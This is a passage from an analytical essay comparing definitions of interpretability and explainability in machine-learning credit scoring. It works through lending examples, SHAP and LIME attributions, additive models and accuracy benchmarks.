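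People judge explanations and interpretations by different standards, so it matters which one the answer is. An explanation has to match what the algorithm did, while an interpretation has to make sense in light of the system's purpose and help someone decide. In the earlier case of the mistyped debt-to-income ratio, "Your record is short and includes a missed payment" would pass as an interpretation but fail as an explanation. Broniatowski notes that users often assume developers implemented the algorithm correctly, and an interpretation gives them little chance to find out otherwise.

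NIST could reply that the two categories are not meant to be exclusive. Broniatowski accepts that the dichotomy isn't absolute and that explanations vary in detail. On this view, "because you missed a payment" is a very short explanation that also conveys a gist. That seems right, but such an answer then has to meet both standards, and a lender could miss this if it treated the answer only as an interpretation.

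Feature attributions are also hard to classify. If the lender uses boosted trees, a post-hoc method might assign the missed payment the largest share of the score. Broniatowski argues that such methods don't communicate the causal mechanism, so the result isn't a full explanation. It isn't an interpretation either, because a list of shares isn't connected to anyone's goals. A person with the right background still has to explain or interpret it. Many tools sold as "explainable AI" would therefore provide neither an explanation nor an interpretation in NIST's sense.

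### Interpretable for whom

An interpretation depends on what readers already know and want, so the same output can be interpretable to one person and not to another. Broniatowski reviews several traits that affect this. People with greater numeracy can get more meaning from percentages and fractions. Some people enjoy mental effort and compare options closely, while others prefer to rely on intuition. In one study, users with a computer science background, especially those with doctoral training, were more likely to find a system useful and trustworthy if they understood how it worked.

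Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability or explainability can apply to everyone, though it may be possible to define one for each intended audience, based on its members' likely skills and traits. A lender would therefore test its refusal letters on people who resemble its declined applicants, because a letter that works for accountants may fail for first-time borrowers. An average can also hide differences within one audience. If 80% of applicants understand the letter and the other 20% mostly struggle with percentages, the letter fails a group that may most need help.

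Readers of the output also have different goals, and the framework's wording favours the lender because it defines interpretability by the purposes the system's designers had in mind. A credit model is designed to help a lender avoid losses, so for that purpose 19.8% means "decline". To an applicant who wants a loan, the same output might mean "try a lender with a higher limit", which no credit model is designed to recommend. Broniatowski's definition is broader because it includes end users' goals and values, but it doesn't specify whose goals count when the lender is the user and the applicant is affected by the result.

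### One requirement, two models

People can easily miss the difference between the vocabularies until they have to build something. Suppose the lender's risk committee writes "The model shall be interpretable" and gives the requirement to two teams.

The first team follows Rudin and much of the machine-learning literature. It discards the lender's boosted trees and builds the three-input scorecard. To show that it has met the requirement, it gives five credit officers the formula and 20 old applications. The officers calculate every score by hand and predict all 20 decisions correctly.

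The second team has read the NIST framework. It keeps the boosted trees and redesigns their output. Loan officers see one of three bands, "approve", "refer" or "decline", with the default rate for each band beside the lender's limit. Declined applicants get a short letter about what the decision means for them and what they could do next. The team shows the letter to 100 past applicants, and 85 can correctly describe its meaning and name a sensible next step.

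Both teams can report success, but each would fail the other's test. Nobody could work out by hand what the boosted trees will decide on an application. And if the scorecard team sent applicants its formula, many of them would not understand a log-odds of −1.4. The committee might discover the problem only when a validator asks the second team for the model's formula, or when complaints arrive about the first team's letters. The EU AI Act raises a similar question because it requires that firms using high-risk systems be able to interpret the output.

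Broniatowski recommends requirements that specify what a system must achieve and leave the design open, such as an accuracy of at least 0.85 from any algorithm. The committee could apply this advice by replacing the word "interpretable" with the two tests:

- Given the model's documentation and an application, a trained credit officer can calculate the score and predict the decision within ten minutes.
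- At least 85% of a representative sample of declined applicants can say what the decision means for them and name one realistic step that would improve their chances.

A scorecard with a good letter could pass both tests. Boosted trees with the same letter could pass only the test with applicants, so the committee would have to decide whether the trees' extra accuracy is worth giving up the credit officers' ability to predict decisions. Neither test shows whether following the letter's advice would lower the risk the model estimates. To find out, the committee would need a third test, in which someone changes an application as the letter suggests and runs the model again.

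## Whether the words name two concepts, one or none

The risk committee's two teams could both report success because "interpretable" had two meanings. The committee could resolve the ambiguity by choosing one, but researchers disagree about how many meanings there are. Some use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, and others treat one as the broader term. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that neither word has a precise meaning when applied to algorithms.

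### Using the words as synonyms

Miller's 2019 review of social science research on explanation equates interpretability with explainability, as Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher report in *What is Interpretability?* (2020). *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that researchers often use "interpretability", "explainability", "transparency" and "understandability" interchangeably. Zhong finds this usage mainly in surveys and applied work.

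The best argument that the two words name one concept is that both refer to the same goal, which is for a person to understand something about a model. A lender wants its staff to understand the scorecard and its applicants to understand why they were refused. Doshi-Velez and Kim's single definition covers both cases.

People can use two words interchangeably even when the words mean different things. Shoppers do this with "weight" and "mass", but physicists need both because an object on the Moon has the same mass as on Earth and about a sixth of the weight. The equivalent test for interpretability and explainability is whether each can change in a model while the other stays the same.

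### Explainability as the broader term

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked people who build and study language technology what the words mean. They wrote to 94 experts and interviewed 15, in nine countries, between December 2023 and September 2024. Their list of interviewees has ten people from industry and five from universities, but elsewhere they give the split as nine and six. One interviewee worked in finance, overseeing models at a large Canadian firm.

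Seven of the 15 interviewees said the terms are interchangeable. Ten said explainability means explaining a model's output, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one put it, and ten said interpretability means understanding the model itself. The groups overlap, so at least two of the seven also gave explainability its own meaning. Even those who used the terms interchangeably tended to see explainability as broader and interpretability as technical.

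The meaning of "broader" is unclear here. The interviewees tied explainability to particular predictions and interpretability to the model as a whole, so explainability is narrower in scope. But they also associated explainability with end users, which makes it broader in audience. Other writers treat the relation as one of inclusion, with Packt's textbook placing interpretability within explainability and Lipton placing post-hoc explanation within interpretability.

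Dhaini and colleagues interviewed fifteen people, whom they found through existing contacts, referrals and online searches. This sample can't show how common each usage is, and they warn against generalising from their percentages. They also asked everyone to "define and differentiate" the words, which may have prompted some people to draw a distinction they don't normally use. Still, the answers suggest that practitioners outside banking are familiar with the contrast that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues draw. The interviewees from industry used the terms more consistently than the academics did. For the rest of their paper, Dhaini and colleagues use "explainability" for both.

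### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus and colleagues, who write mainly about medical AI, want to keep the words apart, but they draw the line in an unusual place. They argue that a neural network is explainable however complex it is. "Explainable" has a different sense here from the working definition, since it doesn't require that anyone can take in the reasons. The argument has five steps:

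1. Whether something is an explanation depends on how it connects certain facts to the result. In one long-standing philosophical account, the connection is a valid deduction from facts and at least one law.
2. Added complexity leaves that connection intact. A deduction with a million premises is as valid as one with three.
3. A network's structure, weights and inputs supply premises from which its output follows, so the output has an explanation.
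4. Understanding requires an explanation and something more, which depends on the person. Complexity can therefore defeat understanding even though it can't defeat explanation.
5. What people lack, then, is an explanation they can understand. To interpret is to turn one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

They make the same case for three other accounts of explanation, based respectively on statistical regularities, causal processes, and the parts and activities of a mechanism.

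For our scorecard, the deduction in step 1 is short, because the refusal follows from the formula, the 10% limit and three facts about the applicant. Nubank's network allows the same kind of deduction, but the premises include 330 million parameters, which would take more than ten years to read aloud at one per second. Erasmus and colleagues would accept this deduction as an explanation, though a very poor one.

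Interpretation is supposed to make an explanation easier to understand. One way is to cover fewer cases. In one of their examples, a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, and a person who cares only about positive numbers can use the simpler rule that the output equals the input. Another way is to approximate the network with a simpler model, such as a small decision tree. A third is to replace an unfamiliar term, as when someone learns that the variable *v* in an account of a breast-scan classifier stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. On this view, a feature attribution is an interpretation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would call it an aid to explainability, so the two groups again use opposite words for the same thing.

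Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, disputes step 2. The four accounts of explanation leave out an influential fifth, the philosopher Philip Kitcher's unificationism, which holds that science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, explain the motion of planets, tides and cannonballs. On this account complexity does matter, because a theory explains less as it needs more kinds of premises. Prasetya argues that the breast-scan classifier needs a huge number of premises, one for each weight, and uses them only to sort images of one kind. Prasetya concludes that neither this classifier nor AI systems in general have a unifying explanation.

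Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation. Kitcher's standard ranks whole sets of arguments by how much they advance understanding, and an argument from a low-ranking set is still a valid deduction. Erasmus and Brunet add that research on networks has some unity, because many systems share training methods and designs. For instance, the design behind the breast-scan classifier can also be used to sort everyday photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

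The reply succeeds on the narrow point, and unificationism would be an awkward standard for lenders anyway. Our scorecard uses very few premises but explains only credit decisions, so it does well on one half of Kitcher's test and badly on the other. Kitcher admits there may be no definite way to weigh the two halves against each other.

The more damaging objection comes from philosophers who hold that an explanation has to suit its audience. Erasmus and colleagues answer that people can explain things they don't understand, as students often do while learning. That is true, but it makes "explainable" a very weak standard. If every network whose weights someone can list is explainable, a supervisor learns nothing by asking whether a bank's network is. Everything the supervisor cares about then depends on how good the interpretation is. Erasmus and colleagues largely agree, since they think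 many calls for explainability are really calls for explanations that people can understand. Both sides also agree that people should stop asking whether AI systems are explainable and ask in what sense they are.

### Krishnan's case against the concept

Krishnan thinks more definitions will not help much. The first half of the argument is about meaning. People commonly call an algorithm interpretable if users can understand it, but nobody has established what it means to understand an algorithm, and it is unclear what users should understand. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists three candidates: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, and the justification for it.

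The inner workings and the justification can diverge, as they did when a typing error inflated our applicant's debt-to-income ratio. Krishnan compares describing a network's inner workings to a person talking about their neurons when asked for their reasons. Until there is an adequate account of the concept, researchers can't tell whether a technical property, such as a cap on the number of rules in a model, captures it.

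The second half concerns purposes. People want interpretability for the sake of something else, and Krishnan argues that they can often get that other thing without it:

- **Justified belief.** On a reliabilist theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. A model's track record could then be enough.
- **Avoiding discrimination.** A lender can compare outcomes between groups, look for bias in the training data and run the model on artificial cases.
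- **Weighing the model against other evidence.** A lender can test which indicators the model tracks. If a loan officer and a model agree while relying on different indicators, their agreement counts for more than if they rely on the same ones.

Krishnan concludes that talk of a "black box problem" mistakes one possible solution for the problem, and so hides the others.

Erasmus and colleagues respond to the charge of unclear meaning by trying to supply the missing definition. They add that the existence of other solutions is no reason to give up defining this one. The philosopher Fleisher instead proposes a unified account of transparency, interpretability and explainability that treats understanding as fundamental and draws on what philosophers of science already say about it. This answers the complaint that "understand" is empty, but people still have to say what they want to understand.

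The strongest objection to the second half of Krishnan's argument comes from Buijsman (2023), who argues in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that people can't tell from a model's good track record whether to trust a particular output. Krishnan could answer that software can flag unusual cases, where models are most likely to fail. Buijsman replies that such software can't separate the unusual cases a model handles reasonably well from those it gets badly wrong.

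Suppose our lender enters 99 in the years-of-history column when the history is unknown. The software flags the application as unusual. Boosted trees may have learned that 99 marks a missing record, and so estimate the risk reasonably. Our scorecard would treat it as 99 years of credit history, subtract 9.9 from the log-odds and approve almost anybody. Because models can treat the same number so differently, someone has to find out how the lender's model uses it.

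A similar difficulty arises when a loan officer disagrees with the scorecard. The officer considers the same three facts but in effect gives debt a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.05. With that weight, z is −2.2 and the probability of default is 9.98%, so the officer thinks the lender should approve our applicant. Listing the indicators doesn't show which is right, because both use the same ones. Comparing the weights shows that they differ only on debt, and the lender can check which weight better fits its past borrowers.

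It is also hard to judge a lending model by its track record, because a lender that declines everyone with a predicted default risk above 10% doesn't find out how many applicants rated at 20% would have repaid. The lender could lend to a few of them at random or buy other lenders' records, but both cost money.

Buijsman doesn't claim to have proved that explanations are necessary. Whether people catch more mistakes when they know a model's reasons is partly an empirical question, and other methods may be good enough where the stakes are lower. Buijsman considers the stakes in credit scoring lower than in life-and-death medical decisions. Krishnan allows that interpretability might be needed for science and public trust, and says her paper makes no decisive case for abandoning the concept.

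Part of this dispute is about what counts as interpretability. Krishnan proposes testing which features a model tracks as one substitute for interpreting it. A lender could discover the problem with the number 99 this way, by changing the entry and running the model again. But Gambhir and colleagues, the physicists who count probing a model's responses as a way of interpreting it, would call this test interpretation. The objection about individual cases applies to relying on track records alone, and Krishnan's list of tools goes beyond them.

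### Explainability as a fit with existing knowledge

Gambhir and colleagues also distinguish the two words differently. They tie explainability to what a field already knows, and hold that interpretability concerns only a model's structure. They point out that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value.

The same goes for a scorecard. Suppose an error in the lender's files changes the weight on missed payments from 0.8 to −0.8. Our applicant's z falls to −3.0, the probability of default drops to 4.7%, and the lender approves the loan partly because of the missed payment. By the physicists' definition, the model is as interpretable as before, because the formula is just as easy to read. But it has become less explainable, because it now contradicts what lenders know about missed payments. Rudin, who ties interpretability to knowledge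 of the domain, could say that the model has become less interpretable. By the definitions of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, neither property has necessarily changed, since staff can still follow the formula and truthfully say that the missed payment counted in the applicant's favour.

Models that are interpretable but unexplained are common in physics. Astronomers use formulas to describe how dark matter is distributed around galaxies. They understand every parameter, but they can't say why the formulas have the shape they do. Credit scoring is similar. Lenders know why missed payments should raise the estimated risk, but no theory predicts a weight of 0.8, which comes from fitting the formula to data on past borrowers.

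Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions follow common usage in AI, but leave open whether those definitions are good. Others were still proposing new distinctions between the two words in the same year. For Zhong, for example, interpreting is making sense of something, and explaining is giving an account of it to someone else, who then has to interpret the account. On this view, an analyst who writes a refusal letter has explained the decision, whether or not the applicant can interpret the letter.

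### Four test cases

If interpretability and explainability are two properties, there should be models that have one without the other. Four invented cases test this.

**A short scorecard with a secret input.** The lender uses the formula z = −4 + 0.04 × debt-to-income + 0.05 × vendor score. The vendor score comes from a data company, which rates past conduct from 0 (safest) to 100 and won't disclose its method. Our applicant has a ratio of 40 and a vendor score of 20, so z is again −1.4. Staff can calculate every result and say that a vendor score of 4 would have meant approval, but they can't say what the applicant did to get a 20.

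Staff can follow the lender's own formula, as they could with the unlabelled inputs A, B and C, so Pérez-Cruz and colleagues could call it interpretable. But the whole path from the applicant's record to the refusal is a black box of the kind Rudin defines by secrecy. Gambhir and colleagues hold that nobody can interpret a model they have no access to, however simple it is. The argument that complexity never prevents explanation doesn't help either, because the vendor's method may be no more complex than our original scorecard, but the lender lacks the premises it needs to deduce the result.

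A decision tree with 500 end points contains 499 tests. If the tree is evenly balanced, each application goes through about nine of them, so a clerk can trace one refusal in a minute, though nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. The trace doesn't show whether a different answer at the first test would have changed the decision, because the application would then have gone through other tests in the other half of the tree.

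Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would judge this tree by its type, while Lipton would judge it by its size. Gambhir and colleagues mention "shallow" trees as examples of models that are both explainable and interpretable, but whether nine levels counts as shallow is debatable. Gilpin and colleagues would consider the single path interpretable but far from complete.

Suppose a boosted-tree model refuses an application and the refusal comes with reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "recent missed payment". Suppose also that every code names an input whose change would have reversed the refusal. (Post-hoc methods may or may not be this accurate.) For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, this is the usual example of explainability without much interpretability.

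Gambhir and colleagues deny that explainable models can generally lack interpretability. They place ensembles of decision trees, which include boosted trees, toward the interpretable end of their scale. In their field, these ensembles are compared with deep networks and with commercial models that nobody outside the company can inspect. Erasmus and colleagues would treat the reason code as a local interpretation of a longer explanation that already exists.

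Suppose the lender sends the original three-input formula, which its staff understand perfectly, to an applicant who doesn't know what a logarithm is. If interpretability belongs to the model's structure, the applicant's confusion doesn't affect it. If it is relative to a person, as it is for Doshi-Velez and Kim and for Zhong, the scorecard is interpretable to the staff but not to the applicant. Sending the formula was a bad way to explain the decision, but the scorecard remains explainable in the working sense, because someone could still tell the applicant in plain words that the missed payment was decisive.

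| | Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Gambhir and colleagues | NIST | Erasmus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard with secret vendor score | Formula interpretable; reasons thin | Vendor's part neither | Mechanism only partly explainable | Explained only from the vendor score onward |
| 500-leaf tree | Both, by type of model | Depends on what counts as shallow | Explainable; meaning for users still missing | Explained; one path is a local interpretation |
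| Boosted trees with reason codes | Explainable, hardly interpretable | Partly interpretable, so possibly explainable | Codes alone may be neither | Explained; codes interpret the explanation |
| Formula sent to a layperson | Interpretable to staff; explainable in plain words | Both, for people who know lending | Explainable, not interpretable | Explained, not understood |

Under the working definitions, a model can have either explainability or interpretability without much of the other, as with the boosted trees and the scorecard with the vendor score, so the two are not the same property.

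However, this result depends on what counts as the model and how the two words are defined. It treats the lender's formula, without the vendor's method, as the model. If the vendor's method is included, the first case is no longer interpretable either, and only the boosted trees separate the two properties. Under the physicists' definitions, the boosted trees don't separate them either. Two concepts also seem too few, because the cases of the large tree and the layperson show a difference between following one decision and following them all, and between what staff and applicants can follow.

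### What a usable definition has to specify

Most of these disagreements arise because a definition is incomplete. A usable definition must specify what someone is supposed to understand, who that person is, why they need to understand it, and how to tell whether they do.

When a lender's formula uses a vendor's score, "the model" might mean the formula alone, the formula together with the vendor's scoring method, or a single refusal. A lender that doesn't say which it means can honestly call the same system interpretable or a black box.

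A definition also has to specify who must be able to understand. Several of the definitions use the phrase "understandable to a human", which is easy to satisfy if one person's understanding is enough but almost impossible if everyone must understand. Zhong defines both terms relative to a person's task and background knowledge, but offers the definitions as concepts, not measurement scales, so a bank that adopted them would still need a standard of success.

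Krishnan's argument adds the question of what interpretability is for. An officer trying to resolve a disagreement with the scorecard needs to know how it weighs debt, while an analyst checking for discrimination may learn more from approval rates than from the weights. A lender that states its purpose can also ask whether a cheaper method would serve that purpose as well, which it can't do while it treats interpretability as a goal in its own right.

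The standard has to fit the purpose. For disagreements between officers and the scorecard, the lender might require that when an officer's estimate of the probability of default differs from the model's by more than five percentage points, the officer can correctly name the input that accounts for most of the difference in at least 18 of 20 test cases. Our officer, who estimated 9.98% when the model estimated 19.8%, would have to name debt. The lender can check the answers by putting the officer's weights into the formula one at a time. Boosted trees have no fixed weights, so the lender would first have to decide what counts as a right answer.

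## Whether explaining a black box can replace an interpretable model

Finance researchers mostly use two feature-attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, to estimate how much each input contributed to a black box's output. Sailer (2026) reviewed 35 studies and found that these were the most common methods in credit risk, market forecasting and fraud detection. Mohsin and Nasim (2025), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, also found that the field relies heavily on post-hoc methods, most often SHAP, other measures of feature importance, and attention mechanisms, which indicate the parts of an input that a neural network weighted most. Their ranking is less certain, because Pamuk (2025) judged in a signed peer review that the study lacks the rigour of a systematic review. Yeo and colleagues covered 69 papers and noticed that most explanations only cite facts behind the output, so they had to search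 specifically for counterfactual ones.

These reviews count published studies, so they show what researchers use, which may differ from what lenders use. Post-hoc methods are popular partly because they are convenient. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that they don't limit a model's complexity or require its owner to disclose the model. A lender could therefore keep its boosted trees and still give reasons for its decisions. Rudin thinks the lender should replace the trees with a model that people can read.

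### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

Imagine filling in an application one input at a time. While the form is blank, the best available figure is the model's average output over all applicants. Filling in the debt-to-income ratio moves that figure, and debt gets the credit for the movement. The next input moves it again, and so on until the figure equals the applicant's own prediction. Since the size of each movement can depend on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of input j is:

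φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants in general. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes this "interventional" version as the widely used one.

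For the three-input scorecard, the formula reduces to a subtraction. Suppose the average applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 30, half a missed payment and six years of history, which gives an average z of −2.7. The declined applicant's ratio of 40 is 10 points above average, so debt's share is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The missed payment's share is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the short history's is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The shares add to 1.3, the distance from −2.7 to the applicant's −1.4. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, because each one moves the score by the same amount whatever the others are.

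With boosted trees, the order in which inputs are added does affect each input's share of the prediction, and the number of sets of inputs to check doubles with every extra input. Three inputs have 8 sets, while the 291 features in Nubank's older credit model have an 88-digit number of them. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes two shortcuts. Kernel SHAP approximates the shares for any model, and Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate them quickly.

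### Two flags and a rule that the shares don't reveal

Suppose a fraud model looks at two flags on a loan application. Flag A means that the applicant has a new address, and flag B means a new employer. Each appears on half of all applications, independently of the other. The model outputs a risk of 1 when exactly one flag is present, and 0 otherwise. (Someone who moved for a new job has both flags, and someone settled has neither.)

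An applicant with flag A alone has a risk of 1, compared with an average of 0.5. Filling in flag A first leaves the risk at 0.5, because flag B is still equally likely to be present or absent. Filling in the absence of flag B raises it to 1, so B is credited with the whole 0.5 increase. In the other order, A is credited with the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each input +0.25.

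An applicant with both flags has a risk of 0. Again the first input changes nothing, and the second moves the figure from 0.5 to 0, so each input gets −0.25. In both cases the shares add up to the gap between the applicant's risk and the average.

Yet someone who sees only the first applicant's result can't recover the rule. A quite different rule, risk = 0.5 + 0.5 × A − 0.5 × B, gives this applicant the same risk and the same two shares:

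| Flags present | Risk if exactly one flag counts | Risk under the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

The rules give opposite answers for a person with flag B alone. Schwartz and colleagues describe SHAP's output as effectively a linear model, and a reader who treats the shares that way would infer the rule in the last column. The shares still rule out a model that simply assigns a risk of 1 to everyone with flag A, because A's share would then be 0.5 and B's would be 0.

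### LIME and the choice of a neighbourhood

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses a second, simple model to explain a black box's output for one application. The analyst makes many altered copies of the application, runs the black box on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The slopes of the linear model are the attributions.

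For the applicant with only flag A, LIME's explanation depends heavily on how "closest" is defined. Only four versions of the application exist: the original, two with one flag changed, and one with both changed. If all four count equally, the best-fitting linear model has slopes of zero, so LIME assigns no importance to either flag. If each change halves a version's weight, the slopes are 0.33 for A and -0.33 for B. If each change cuts the weight to a tenth, they are 0.82 and -0.82. The model and the applicant are the same in all three cases, and none of these settings is a mistake.

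### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case against explaining black boxes first appeared in 2018 and reached a journal in 2019. Its premises are roughly these:

1. An explanation that always agreed with the black box would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation therefore differs from the model for some inputs.
2. Where it differs, it misleads, and the person reading it usually can't tell which cases those are.
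3. On structured data, meaning tables of meaningful inputs such as income and missed payments, interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
4. In high-stakes decisions, a misleading explanation can do serious harm.

If all of these hold, a lender that explains a black box risks error for no benefit, so it should use an interpretable model instead.

The first premise fits LIME well, because LIME fits a second model that may disagree with the original. It does not fit SHAP as well. The SHAP shares of +0.25 are a correct answer to a question about averages, not an inaccurate copy of the fraud model, but a reader may mistake them for the answer to another question, such as what would happen to a person with flag B alone. A partial statement can also be true. "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan" leaves out nearly everything about a model, but the lender can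 verify it by running the model once. Rudin's argument depends on the weaker claim that people will often draw false conclusions from partial accounts, which is an empirical question.

The argument depends most on its third premise. Without it, a lender could admit that its explanations sometimes mislead but still defend the black box because it identifies more bad loans. Rudin supports the premise partly by noting that a dataset often permits many models of nearly equal accuracy. If there are enough of them, some are probably simple. Yeo and colleagues disagree, arguing that readable models miss complex relationships and often perform less well than people want.

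### How to read an additive model

Much of the recent case for interpretable models rests on a type that sits between the scorecard and boosted trees. A generalised additive model replaces the straight-line effect of each scorecard input with a curve:

z = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

To score someone, a person looks up each input on its own chart, adds the results to the constant β₀, and converts the total into a probability as before. Suppose our lender fits such a model, with a constant of −4 and these values on its curves:

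| Input | What each value adds to z |
|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20: +0.8; 30: +1.0; 40: +1.9; 50: +3.1 |
| Missed payments | 0: 0; 1: +1.0; 2: +1.4; 3: +1.6 |
| Years of credit history | 2: −0.3; 5: −0.8; 10: −1.1; 15: −1.2 |

Our applicant's total is −4 + 1.9 + 1.0 − 0.3 = −1.4, the same as on the scorecard. But the charts show that the debt ratio hardly matters below 30 and matters a great deal above it. Cutting the ratio from 40 to 30 would lower the probability of default to 9.1%, within the lender's 10% limit, compared with 13.0% on the straight-line scorecard. The first missed payment also counts for more than the second and third together, which no single weight could express.

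The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a leading version of this model. It learns its curves from small decision trees. Each tree uses one input to correct the remaining errors, then the next tree does the same with the next input, and the cycle may repeat up to ten thousand times. The finished model can contain as many trees as a black box, but all the trees for debt add up to a single curve for debt. Ordinary boosted trees can't be combined this way because each tree mixes several inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the EBM's explanation of each prediction exact, because the contributions an applicant sees are the numbers the model added up. The paper also describes the EBM as about as accurate as the best black boxes.

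A purely additive model can't represent the two-flag rule. Neither flag raises the risk on average, so both curves are flat and the model predicts 0.5 for everyone. Adding a term for a pair of inputs fixes this. For two flags, the term is a four-cell table; for two numerical inputs, it is a surface that can be shown as a heat map. The EBM can find and include such terms.

Pair terms are harder to read. In a model that Schwartz and colleagues trained on LendingClub loans, the term for income and loan size seemed to make people with high salaries and small loans riskier than people with low salaries and large loans, which makes no financial sense. The separate curves for income and loan size looked reasonable. The pair term only corrects those curves, so the total may have been sensible too, but a reader would have to add all three to find out. Schwartz and colleagues found that they could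 do without pair terms, since including up to nine of them improved the F1 score, which balances missed defaults against false alarms, by at most 0.4%.

### Accuracy on credit data

The best-known test of Rudin's third premise in lending was a 2018 contest. FICO and its academic partners released records of about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines and asked entrants to build and explain a black box that predicted serious late payment. A Duke University team that included Rudin instead submitted an interpretable model, which combined several small scorecards into a larger one. Rudin later reported that the methods the team tried, from neural networks to classical statistics, differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, and that interpretable models matched the best black box.

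That was a single dataset with 23 inputs that FICO had already derived from credit reports, so it suited simple models. Later comparisons use more data and measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer (0.5 for random guessing).

| Data | Logistic regression | Alternative | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans (Schwartz and colleagues) | 0.665 | 0.674 (EBM) | 0.669 |
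| Taiwanese credit cards (*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*) | 0.719 | 0.776 (partly opaque hybrid) | 0.775 |

Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on loans up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from roughly the next three years, which resembles how a lender would use them. The additive model beat the boosted trees by only 0.006, which is too small a lead to settle which type is better. The researchers didn't tune any of the three models extensively, so a specialist might get more out of the trees. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a lender must give up accuracy to get a readable model. They also reduced the 87 inputs to the 10 most important with little loss, which makes the model much easier for a person to understand because it has 10 curves instead of 87.

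On the Taiwanese data the gap is much larger. If a lender there used logistic regression instead of boosted trees, it would rank 5.6 more pairs in every 100 in the wrong order. That exceeds the gain of 3 to 5 points in the older benchmark of 41 methods. The alternative in this row is not a fully interpretable model, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap an additive model would close. It does show that the claim "interpretable models are as accurate" can hold for one readable model but not another on the same data.

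The hybrid starts from a logistic regression and adds a correction from boosted trees. For each borrower it also reports what portion of the prediction came from the readable part:

ρ = p / (p + |c|)

where p is the probability from the logistic regression and c is the correction. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* calls a prediction fully interpretable when ρ is at least 0.9. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese test cases qualified, and they were mostly the riskiest, with a default rate of 69.5%. Part of this comes from the formula. For our applicant, with p at 19.8%, a correction of 5 percentage points gives a ρ of 0.80. For a safe applicant with p at 2%, the same correction gives 0.29, so the paper would class that prediction as driven by machine learning.

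The hybrid can also distribute its readable decisions unevenly. In survey data from four East African countries, rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to fall in the opaque region, and people with primary education or less were 32 points more likely than those with more schooling. The model predicted who had a bank account rather than who would default, so the figures may not carry over to lending. Still, a lender that averaged ρ over all its customers would miss such a pattern.

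A lender can also keep boosted trees and impose monotonicity constraints, such as the rule that estimated risk never falls as missed payments rise. The training program enforces this by rejecting splits that would break the rule and limiting the values at the ends of the branches. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets, from 1,000 German credit records to more than a million LendingClub loans, using three popular programs. On the large datasets, constraints typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.2%, or about 0.001 on a score of 0.67. The loss reached 2% to 3% on smaller datasets where the constraints covered many inputs.

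Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) also found in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* that a constrained XGBoost model performed worse. The constraints pushed everyone's estimated probability of default toward the average, which made it harder to tell defaulters from repayers. The ranking of the most important inputs barely changed.

Koklev treats monotonicity constraints as a way to gain interpretability with little loss of predictive performance, and they do provide some. Staff can truthfully tell any applicant that clearing a missed payment will never raise the estimated risk. But they cannot calculate a score from that, or tell whether clearing the payment would be enough for approval. By the working definition, a constrained model of ten thousand trees is a little more interpretable than an unconstrained one and far less interpretable than an EBM.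 The small performance losses Koklev reports therefore bring only a small gain in interpretability.

The third premise therefore holds up reasonably well for tables of ready-made inputs, provided that the interpretable model can fit nonlinear relationships. It applies much less to lenders that feed raw records into their models. Nubank's network takes a sequence of transactions directly, which no additive model can do. Someone would first have to turn the sequence into meaningful inputs, which is the work the network replaced.

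### How far attributions can be trusted

If the lender keeps a black box, the reasons it extracts from the model may be unstable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) and by Slack and colleagues (2020) as showing that small changes in the data or the sampling can materially alter explanations. Two nearly identical applicants might then receive different reasons for the same refusal.

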